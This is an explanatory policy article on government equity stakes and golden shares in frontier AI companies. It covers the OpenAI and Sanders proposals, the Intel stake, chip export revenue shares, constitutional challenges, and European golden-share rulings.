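# Government equity stakes and golden shares in frontier AI companies

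## What has been proposed for AI companies and how each plan would work

A government has an equity stake in a frontier AI company when it owns part of a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The idea appeared in a chief executive's essay in 2021, and by 2026 it had become the subject of a US Senate bill and talks with the White House. All four companies are American or American-owned, and the most detailed plans also come from the United States.

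### What a share gives its holder

A share gives its holder a claim on a company's value, which the holder can collect through dividends (cash the company chooses to pay out) or by selling the share. Most shares also carry votes, most importantly on who sits on the board of directors, and a large shareholder can sometimes negotiate a board seat. A deal can separate these rights. A government with a passive stake keeps the claim on value but takes no board seat and agrees not to vote independently on most matters. A golden share, often a single share with no investment value, instead lets the government veto a list of decisions, as the US government can at US Steel.

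People want public ownership of AI companies for two reasons, which call for different rights. The first is to let citizens share the income if AI shifts it from workers to the companies' owners. A fund holding non-voting shares could pay every citizen a dividend, but it would have no say over a dangerous model. The second reason is to control what the companies build and release. A golden share could let the government block a release, even if the share paid no dividends.

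A company can give the state a stake without anyone buying it, simply by creating new shares. Suppose the company has N shares and the state is to end up with a fraction s of the total. If the company issues x new shares to the state, x/(N + x) has to equal s, which gives

x = N × s/(1 − s).

To give the government a 50% stake, a company with 100 shares issues 100 new ones. For a 5% stake, it issues about 5.3. The government pays nothing for the shares, so the company is worth roughly the same as before, but that value is spread over more shares and the existing owners hold a smaller percentage. This is called dilution. The old shares lose half their value in the first case and a twentieth in the second, so the existing shareholders bear the full cost of the government's stake.

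### The American Equity Fund

Well before the current round of proposals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, and that governments should therefore tax capital instead of work. Under his plan, an "American Equity Fund" would each year collect 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain valuation, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately owned land, paid in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual distribution of both dollars and shares.

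Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year in ten years' time. He assumed that US companies, worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value over that period, to $160 trillion combined. He also assumed that the new taxes would reduce that total by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% levy on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which is close to his estimate.

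That calculation includes all corporate value, although the levy would apply only to companies above a threshold. On the same numbers, only about $5,100 of the payment would be cash from land. The other $8,500 would be shares, which recipients would have to sell if they needed the money for rent.

The levy's effect on ownership also compounds. If a company pays by issuing new shares worth 2.5% of the total each year, its original owners hold about 78% after ten years and half after about 27. But the shares go to individual citizens, so no government office accumulates a block of votes. The American Equity Fund is a plan to distribute wealth and contains almost nothing about control of the companies. Among other difficulties, Altman noted that companies would have a reason to return cash to shareholders instead of investing it in growth. He proposed phasing the levy in, with the full rate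 applying only once the economy had grown by 50%.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI returned to the theme in April 2026 with a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose main proposal was a Public Wealth Fund. A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for citizens and may pay them dividends. Under OpenAI's plan, AI companies would supply part of the starting capital. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses, and citizens would share the returns. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the paper's central promise of a fund for "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets". The paper gave no percentage. On its page for the paper, OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion.

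Altman pitched a government stake to President Donald Trump in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, which relays reporting by NOTUS. Officials and companies had discussed firms giving up shares voluntarily, with a dividend to all American households as one use of the proceeds. Trump confirmed the idea on 5 June 2026, telling reporters that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that AI executives would probably visit the White House the following week. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) also describes a meeting that week at which Altman told Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies, but not the 50% that Sanders wanted.

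In early July, the Financial Times reported a plan for each of the leading US developers to put 5% of its shares into a common vehicle, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. The vehicle would be modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $43 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web (2026), so the Treasury would pay nothing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes another possible route, which would put shares into "Trump accounts", the federal government's investment accounts for children. A common vehicle would hold one block of shares that someone has to vote, while individual accounts would spread the ownership, much as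 the American Equity Fund would.

The 5% figure is less certain than the coverage made it seem. It comes from two unnamed people, who called the talks "conceptual" and said the plan might need an act of Congress. A week later, in an interview covered by Fortune (2026), Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". The public accounts also lack basic terms: whether the shares would carry votes, who would cast them, and whether the 5% would shrink as the companies issued more stock.

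### What Anthropic has endorsed

Sanders lists Anthropic, with OpenAI, among the supporters of a public fund. In his June 2026 op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that Anthropic had "proposed the creation of" national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. His description of the funds comes from a heading in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a survey of nine kinds of policy that economists and other outside experts had suggested. Anthropic stopped well short of proposing the funds itself. It placed them among ideas for fast-moving scenarios with dramatic job losses, and wrote that the proposals "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions".

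Anthropic published its recommendations in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and they depend on how high unemployment goes. At around 5%, it recommends letting more people hold existing "pre-distributive capital accounts", which are investment accounts that give people assets before any job loss. It would also expand what the accounts may contain, since they can currently hold index funds but not a direct stake in AI companies. Unemployment was 4.3% when the framework came out (Fortune, 2026), so this recommendation is the closest to applying. The framework mentions sovereign wealth models and equity sharing only for "unprecedented" unemployment, as things new policy "might include", and Anthropic says it is less certain of the right answers in that case.

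Anthropic has backed AI shares in individuals' accounts. Neither document endorses a 5% donation to the government, a 50% transfer, or a government vote in Anthropic's decisions. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a source who said the two had not discussed a stake as of early July.

### The Sanders bill, step by step

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825. It is the only one of these plans with complete legal text, and the only one designed to secure both money and control.

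The bill would tax any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. AI business includes developing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, running large AI data centres, making the chips and servers that go into them, and building advanced robots. The tax would therefore apply well beyond the frontier AI companies, including to chipmakers that have never trained a model.

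A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business. The separated AI company could not run, own, finance or share directors with a non-AI business, and no entity engaged in another business could hold it. Google DeepMind would have to leave Alphabet, Google's parent company, within those 90 days. Read literally, the last condition would also apply to an outside investor that has another business, though the text does not define "held".

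The company must pay the tax entirely in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the total. By the formula above, this doubles the share count. The new shares must match the existing ones class by class, so if founders hold shares with extra votes, the government would receive an equal number of them. The bill overrides any company rule that would prevent this. A company that underpays owes enough shares to bring the Treasury's stake to 60%. Whether Congress may compel such a transfer without compensation is a separate constitutional question.

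**Later share issues.** Unlike most stakes, the fund's would not shrink when a company issued new shares, because the company would have to give the fund one free share for every share it issued to an investor or employee. Suppose a company is worth $200 million after the transfer, with the fund owning half, and it raises $20 million from new investors. The company is then worth $220 million, and the fund's half is worth $110 million. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $20 million they put in, which leaves $90 million for the earlier private owners, who had $100 million before. Each dollar raised would therefore move fifty cents from those owners to the fund, giving the company a strong reason to borrow instead or to build less.

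Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three), and the Senate would confirm them. Seats would go to people with backgrounds in fields including labour, fund management, AI, privacy and security. Commissioners would serve five-year terms and could not own AI shares. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The plan guarantees some party balance by allowing no more than four commissioners from any one party. Sanders's office also describes the lists as bipartisan, although one party can hold both of the posts that draw them up.

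The commission must place as many representatives on each board as its shares allow. Directors ordinarily owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders. The fund's representatives would instead pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and nobody could sue them for it. They would have to keep the company solvent, but they would not have to make it profitable.

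With half the votes, the fund could block any resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one on its own. Sanders's op-ed promised "equal representation" on each board, but the bill guarantees only the seats the fund can win with its shares.

Another clause forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. Sanders said when he introduced the bill that the public must be able to slow AI down. If the commission voted for the same delay at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for that purpose, a company could plausibly argue that the commission had broken the clause.

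The bill authorises annual spending equal to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a separate law to release the money. Congress could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

Raising the cash would also be difficult. Under the bill, no distribution may require the fund to sell shares, so the obvious source is dividends, which go to all shareholders alike. For a fund that owns half of each company to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their market value. Companies that are putting everything they earn or borrow into data centres do not pay dividends on that scale. Unless the commission chose to sell shares anyway and give up part of its 50%, the early payments would probably be far smaller than the headline figure.

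### What each person would get

That figure comes from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Reports of OpenAI's offer include no payout rate, but applying the same 5% makes the plans comparable.

| Stake | Value of stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
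|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at an assumed $2 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | about $15 |
| 5% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $100 |
| 50% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |

The second row uses $2 trillion, a round number for illustration and not a reported price, to allow for rising valuations. By October 2026, the newsletter writer Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, was describing the approaching stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic as "multi-trillion dollar". The third row overstates the value of the 5% offer, because the bill's $14 trillion of companies include chipmakers and data centre owners as well as the developers OpenAI had in mind.

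Alaska's fund holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026), or roughly $123,000 for every resident, and will pay $1,200 per person in 2026. A 5% stake in OpenAI, at a valuation of $852 billion, would be worth about $125 for every American. A fund built on that stake could follow Alaska's rules, but it could not make payments as large unless AI companies became worth many times more.

Sanders's office calculated the $7 trillion figure "at current valuations", which investors set for companies whose directors are supposed to pursue the shareholders' interest. Investors would very likely pay less once a commission with other duties held half the votes and a company had to give away another share for every new one it sold. The bill's control provisions would therefore probably reduce the value of the shares it transfers, though no one knows by how much.

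In its summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in the narrow sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares and, as a shareholder, would not owe a failed company's debts. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies.

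The claim is wrong about public wealth. The fund would be the largest shareholder in each of these companies, so it would lose money when their shares fell. If prices halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would drop to about $515. The payment would fall quickly because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year. Households and health programmes that relied on the money would have less, and Congress would be under pressure to make up the difference. The bailout ban covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still rescue a company with other money. The Decoder observes of the OpenAI offer that a government has more reason to rescue a company if it owns a stake.

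### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier AI company had publicly agreed to give the US government a stake. In October, Cameron still described the AI wealth fund as an idea that was circulating. The administration has taken shares in other companies, most prominently about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but Fortune reported that the national sovereign wealth fund Trump proposed in February 2025 had made little progress by the end of July.

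The Sanders bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and no action since. In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it expires, and Sanders or another member would have to reintroduce it. Republican control ends the same day, but a new version would still need either the signature of a president who has talked only of a partnership or enough votes to override a veto.

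## How governments acquire stakes and what the stakes return

Since 2025, the US government has acquired stakes in dozens of companies outside frontier AI, and foreign state funds have bought shares directly in AI developers. These deals show what a state can offer in exchange for shares and how much of the return it can spend.

### Converting grants into shares

The largest American deal is with Intel. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, the Biden administration had promised the company up to $11 billion in grants. Intel had received $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the payments in March 2025, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Five months later, Intel agreed to issue new shares to the government in exchange for the remaining money.

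Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies must file after major events, sets out the terms. The government would pay out $8.87 billion, of which $5.7 billion was factory grants and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme. Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, at an average of $20.47 each. A court filing covered in Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* suggests that this price came from dividing the grant money by the number of shares that make up 9.9%, so it probably did not result from bargaining over what Intel was worth.

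The Commerce Department received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money. If that programme ends early, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half.

The stake is passive, so the Commerce Department has no board seat and must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as a proposal to breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. The department also holds a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At Intel's late-November share price of $57.40, using the warrant would earn the government about $9 billion at the other shareholders'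 expense. The warrant therefore lets the government penalize a sale of the factories without a vote. A contract with an AI developer could attach the same penalty to a sale to a foreign buyer.

In exchange for its shares, the government gave up most of the conditions on the grants. According to a second *Form 8-K* (2025), filed after closing, Intel no longer had to reach construction milestones before receiving money, follow the grant's workforce rules or share a project's cash flow above set thresholds. It still faced limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and could not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks. The government now has a claim on the whole company instead of on cash from particular factories, and it has much less say over what Intel does with the money.

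A federal court is considering whether the CHIPS Act allowed this exchange. The shareholder Richard Paisner sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes internal papers from the case. A Commerce lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's directors recorded that the terms were not attractive and approved them two days later. Intel says its board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly permits the deal. The judge will hear the case on 10 December.

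A close precedent is the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, when the Federal Reserve demanded 79.9% of the company as a condition of an $85 billion loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed's power to lend did not include a power to demand shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, finding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to the shareholder who had sued. Paisner may avoid that obstacle because he is suing on Intel's behalf.

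### What the Intel stake is worth

On 27 November 2026, the full 433.3 million Intel shares were worth about $25 billion, nearly three times the $8.9 billion in grants. If Commerce had received none of the escrowed shares by then, its holding would have been worth about $15.8 billion. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the full stake at $61 billion at the record close on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. The gain over the grants was about $52 billion at the June peak, though Trump said on 2 July, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months".

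The government cannot spend any of this until Intel pays a dividend or Commerce sells shares. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024. The agreement barred sales for the first year and now allows them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks sell a large block to many investors. Such an offering usually requires a discount, and news that the government was selling could push the price down further. Selling would also end the strategic role that officials cited as a reason for buying. The proceeds of a sale would ordinarily go to the Treasury, and Congress would have to decide how to spend them.

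The federal budget barely reflects the gain because its rules count a share purchase as spending and provide few ways to record the returns, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. If the government sold its entire stake at the late-November price, it would make a one-time profit of about $16 billion over the value of the grants, or $47 per American.

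The US government later sold the stakes it took in AIG and General Motors during the financial crisis. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve together made about $22.7 billion on AIG. The Treasury put $49.5 billion into General Motors and recovered about $39 billion. Many economists still defend the car rescue despite this loss because it saved jobs and suppliers.

### The wider American wave

Intel is one of many deals, but it accounts for about a third of the money. The fullest public count, by the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, stood at 30 deals worth $26.7 billion when Roytburg wrote in July 2026. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) reports that it had reached 39 deals worth $27.7 billion by the end of that month. By late October, the Wall Street Journal had counted 43 deals covering more than 40 companies, and the think tank's estimate was about $30 billion, according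 to *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Most of the recent additions are small.

The Commerce Department leads with 24 of the 39 deals in Hillman's July count, including Intel and a group of quantum computing companies. The Defense Department had nine, many of them in critical minerals. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal development bank, had six, and the Energy Department had two. (Some deals involve more than one agency.)

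Many of these deals combine shares with other support. In the July 2025 agreement with the rare-earth producer MP Materials, the Defense Department took a 15% stake for $400 million. It also promised to buy all the company's magnets for ten years above a minimum price, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. Such a price guarantee can raise the value of the government's own shares, so a rising share price does not prove that the whole deal made money for taxpayers.

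Few of the agencies have clear authority to own shares. Congress gave that power to the Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration, a former Pentagon official wrote in the Financial Times' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. For its other deals, the administration relies on laws such as the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations used for grants, loans and purchases. Senator Jack Reed argued in Defense One (2026) that the Defense Production Act "does not mention equity investments at all", and said the White House budget office had asked for a law to authorise them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted a Pentagon account that could invest up to $500 million in companies producing critical materials or batteries (Reason, *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of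 Companies*, 2026), which would not cover a stake in OpenAI.

Disclosure is also poor. Roytburg found no consolidated federal list of the holdings, and unlisted companies file no public accounts of their deals. By contrast, when Congress created the 2008 rescue fund, it also created a special inspector general who reported every quarter. Unless Congress wrote reporting rules into the law, a stake in an AI developer would have the same gap, at least until the developer listed its shares.

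### A share of revenue as the price of permission

Frontier AI companies have no unpaid federal grants on Intel's scale for the government to convert into equity. But they may need its permission to sell abroad, and it has already charged chipmakers for that permission. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for export licences. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* treats the arrangement as related to the equity deals because it can also earn the government money.

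A revenue share has advantages over stock for the Treasury because it pays in cash, requires no valuation and is due even when the company makes no profit. But the amount depends on sales, and in late 2025 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia also told investors in August 2025 that the US government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

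The terms changed in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026, he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including the H200 and the MI308. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, and those bound for China would pass through the United States for testing, so the government could collect its percentage when they arrived.

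The likely reason for this detour is a clause in the US Constitution that bars any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. The Supreme Court has enforced it strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge of just 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because a charge based on value was not a fee for using the harbour. A 15% share of export revenue looks much more like a tax than that charge did. Export control law also forbids fees for licence applications. An import tariff falls outside the clause's wording, although a challenger could argue that a tariff aimed at goods bound for China is in effect an export tax. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to bring that case, since they could lose the sales as well.

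### State funds as ordinary investors

A government can also buy shares on the same terms as other investors. The sale is voluntary, and the government's fund needs only its authority to invest. Because the state pays full price, it does not get the immediate gain that the US government got by buying Intel shares at a discount.

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined the first funding round of the Paris-based AI developer Mistral in June 2023, when the company raised €105 million. Bpifrance took part again in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led that round with €1.3 billion and received about 11% of the company and a seat on a committee that advises on strategy. Mistral did not announce a comparable right for Bpifrance or publish the bank's share of the round.

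MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has invested in rival American developers. It joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and xAI's $6 billion round that December, and was one of the lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. The companies did not announce how much MGX contributed to each round or whether it received a board seat. Foreign state funds have a reason to stay passive, because under US law a board seat or access to technical secrets can subject even a small investment to national security review.

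An investor with a small stake cannot win a shareholder vote alone, but it can negotiate for information and decide whether to invest again. That decision matters to companies that raise money every few months. In a 2025 staff memo that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even purely financial investment from Gulf states could give them some soft power, because the company would hope for their money in later rounds. A government that gets its shares free and never invests again does not have this leverage.

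The UK launched a £500 million (about $675 million) fund in 2026 to back domestic AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The whole fund would buy less than 0.1% of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. In a young company, the same money could buy a substantial stake and perhaps a board seat. Ordinary investment therefore gives a medium-sized country some influence over its own start-ups, but very little over American developers such as OpenAI.

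### Compulsory transfer

The Sanders bill would take half of each company without compensation. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts do not usually treat a tax as a taking, and the bill calls its levy a tax. But the form of payment may matter. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate growers for the raisins it required them to set aside, even though it might lawfully have limited how much they could sell. Challengers would compare the shares to the raisins. The government would answer that the company creates new shares and investors keep all the shares they already own. That answer is weaker when the new shares carry half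 the company's value and votes. A small levy that companies could choose to pay in cash would be easier to defend, because shares would then be just one way to pay it.

The other argument is that the levy is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. A tax on owning property is direct, and dividing this one by population would be unworkable, because a state with few AI shareholders would owe as much per resident as California. Challengers would say that a levy on shares taxes property, because nobody has received any income. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can tax gains that the owner has not yet realised, and four justices signalled that it cannot. The government would call the levy an excise on doing AI business as a corporation. The Court accepted that description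 of a corporate tax in 1911, but companies paid that tax in cash, at 1% of their income.

A donated stake such as OpenAI's 5% would avoid both arguments if the company were free to refuse. The Intel case shows how a shareholder might argue that it was not, especially where the government also controls licences or contracts the company needs.

### Shares or cash

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz argue for payment in shares in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law*. Their proposal is easiest to defend for a company that is valuable but unprofitable. The US corporate tax takes 21% of profits, and since 2025 companies have been able to deduct most equipment and domestic research costs immediately, so an AI developer can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and owe almost nothing. An annual cash tax of 2.5% on the company's value would raise money sooner, but OpenAI, valued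 at $852 billion, would have to find about $21 billion a year while also paying for data centres, whereas issuing new shares would require no cash.

This advantage is smaller for a company that can raise billions from investors, because it could sell them new shares and pay the tax with the proceeds. Existing owners would be diluted about as much either way. If the company pays in shares, the government holds the new shares instead of investors and bears the loss if their price falls. Payment in shares helps most when a company cannot find buyers at a reasonable price, or when the government wants to be an owner.

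Payment in shares also avoids some arguments about valuation. A government can take 2.5 per cent of a company's shares whether the company is worth $852 billion or a tenth of that, while a cash tax on value requires a valuation. For an unlisted company, the headline valuation is often misleading. Recent investors may hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid first if the company fails, and the headline valuation applies their price to every share. A government that received ordinary shares would then own a stake worth less than the same percentage of the headline valuation. It would still need a valuation where the AI business is part of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is.

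The state already has a claim on every profitable company through the corporate tax. If the tax rate is t and the state also owns a fraction s of the shares, its combined claim on pre-tax profit is

t + s(1 − t).

At a 21% tax rate, a 5% stake raises the government's claim on a company's pre-tax profit from 21% to just under 25%, so over the long run the public would receive about as much from the stake as from a four-point increase in the company's tax rate. A 50% stake would raise the claim to 60.5%. If investors value OpenAI at $852 billion because they expect that much in after-tax profit, and the company ends up paying the full 21%, the government's future tax receipts are worth about $226 billion today. A 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion.

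In practice, the tax claim is worth less than that because companies use past losses to reduce later tax bills, deduct the stock they pay to employees and book some profit abroad. A share gives its holder a claim on profit wherever the company books it. Congress could close much of the gap by changing the tax rules, but it could also cut the rate later. A share transfer would be harder to reverse, which appeals to people who expect AI companies to gain political power.

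Risk is the main financial argument against shares. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies with significant AI activities already make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500. A slump in AI would therefore reduce both the government's tax revenue and the value of its stake. Supporters can argue that if AI replaces workers on a large scale, income and payroll taxes will fall while AI shares probably rise, so the fund would have money when households needed it most. This would work only if the government owned the companies that end up earning the profits. A stake in one company can serve this purpose badly, as when Intel's shares fell 60% in under five months during a year of enormous spending on AI.

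If the aim is to raise money for the public, a cash tax works better than an equity stake once the companies are profitable. It requires no board seats or share sales, and the government can put the proceeds into a fund that owns shares in thousands of businesses. Before then, Congress could let companies that are short of cash pay the tax in non-voting shares, and require the Treasury to sell those shares on a fixed schedule. The public would miss some of the gain if AI companies' share prices keep rising, but its income would not depend on picking the right developer.

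## How golden shares give a government a veto

A government that doesn't need income from a company can gain control over it with very little stock. The US government's single share in U.S. Steel pays nothing but lets the president stop the company from closing a plant, while its large stake in Intel is passive.

### One share against all the others

A company's charter, known in Britain as its articles of association, sets out what the company may do and who has to approve it. To create a golden share, the company amends the charter to add a new class of stock and a list of decisions that need the consent of whoever holds it. It then issues one share of that class to the government. The other shareholders vote as before, but they cannot override a refusal. If factory sales are on the list and the government refuses one, the company cannot validly make the sale, even if 99% of the other shareholders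 want it.

Golden shares usually also require consent for changes to the charter, because shareholders could otherwise amend it to delete the veto. U.S. Steel's clause covers changes made through a merger too, because the company could otherwise merge into a new one that had no such clause. Any listed act done without consent is "null and void ab initio", meaning that in law it never happened, so a buyer who ignored the veto would risk having to give back what it bought.

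The holder of a golden share can block the decisions on the list, but cannot order the company to invest or to stop doing something the list leaves out. The company has to ask before it makes a listed decision, which in practice gives the holder a little more power than the veto alone. Yin Ranran, a lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026), points out that the veto also gives regulators sensitive information and leverage over key decisions.

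A government selling a company it owns can write the veto into the company's charter before the sale. If the company is already privately owned, the government has to persuade the existing owners. An American company normally needs a board resolution and a majority of shareholder votes to amend its charter, so the government must have something to offer or withhold.

### Britain's privatized companies

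Britain introduced golden shares in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies to private investors. According to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), the government wanted to keep some control over these companies and protect them from hostile foreign takeovers. The typical share had a face value of £1. It usually protected a rule that nobody could hold more than 15% of the voting stock, and often required the government's consent to sell major assets or wind up the company. Some shares had no end date, while others lasted only a few years, long enough for managers to get used to the stock market.

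The British government did not always use its golden shares. Its share in Britoil, a North Sea oil company, let it outvote all other shareholders if a bidder tried to take control. When BP bid for Britoil in December 1987, the Treasury said it would use that power. Two months later it agreed not to, after BP gave assurances about Britoil's future in Scotland, and the takeover went ahead. The government's share in the carmaker Jaguar capped any holding at 15% until the end of 1990. Jaguar's managers were counting on that cap while they negotiated a limited alliance with General Motors. In October 1989 the government announced it would lift the cap early if the shareholders agreed. Ford then bought the whole company for £1.6 billion.

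Both clauses were legally sound, but ministers had come to prefer the takeover, or at least did not want to be the ones to stop it. A veto allows the government to block a takeover but does not oblige it to, so anyone else who relies on the veto, such as Jaguar's managers, depends on what the government will want several years later. A veto can still give the government bargaining power when it eventually consents, as at Britoil, where BP had to bargain for consent.

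The government still has special shares in BAE Systems, which makes weapons, and Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. Both companies limit any foreign shareholder to 15% of the votes. BAE's chief executive must be British, and Rolls-Royce needs the government's consent to sell its nuclear business. The government seems much less likely to grant a waiver like Jaguar's here, because it depends on both companies for defence. But it is hard to say how much the shares add, because the government also has influence as a major customer of both companies, and since 2022 it has been able to block a foreign takeover under a general national security law.

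### What the European Court of Justice allowed

Golden shares spread to other European countries in the 1990s and soon conflicted with the EU treaties' rules on the free movement of capital, which prohibit restrictions on investment between member states and between member states and the rest of the world. Investors are less likely to buy into a company if a minister can limit their holding or overrule the company's decisions, and the European Court of Justice treats that deterrent as a restriction even if foreigners are still allowed to buy shares. A state can justify the restriction only if it serves an overriding public interest, such as public security, and goes no further than necessary.

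The European Court of Justice applied this test to three countries on 4 June 2002. Portugal had limited foreign holdings in privatized companies and required the finance minister's approval for any stake above 10%. Portugal lost, partly because the limits openly discriminated against foreigners and partly because, according to the court's press release, a state's financial interests can never justify such a restriction.

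France had a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. A decree required investors to get the economy minister's approval before going above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, according to the judgment on BAILII, a database of court decisions. The minister could also stop Elf from transferring control of four subsidiaries. The court accepted the decree's purpose, which was to secure oil supplies in a crisis. But France lost as well, because the decree did not specify when the minister would refuse, so investors could not predict or contest a decision.

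Belgium won. Its golden shares covered two companies that ran gas and pipeline networks, and the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) sets out how they worked:

- If a company wanted to sell its pipelines, pledge them as security or change their use, it had to notify the energy minister, who had 21 days to object.
- Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a decision contradicted national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it.
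- That request suspended the decision. If the minister did not annul it within eight working days, it became final.

Under Belgium's golden shares, no company needed approval in advance, and the minister's silence counted as consent. The minister could step in only over strategic assets and only where energy policy was at risk, and had to give written reasons that a court could review. The European Commission, which had brought the case, argued that Belgium could have relied on licences or long-term supply contracts instead. The court was not convinced that these would let the government react quickly enough in a crisis.

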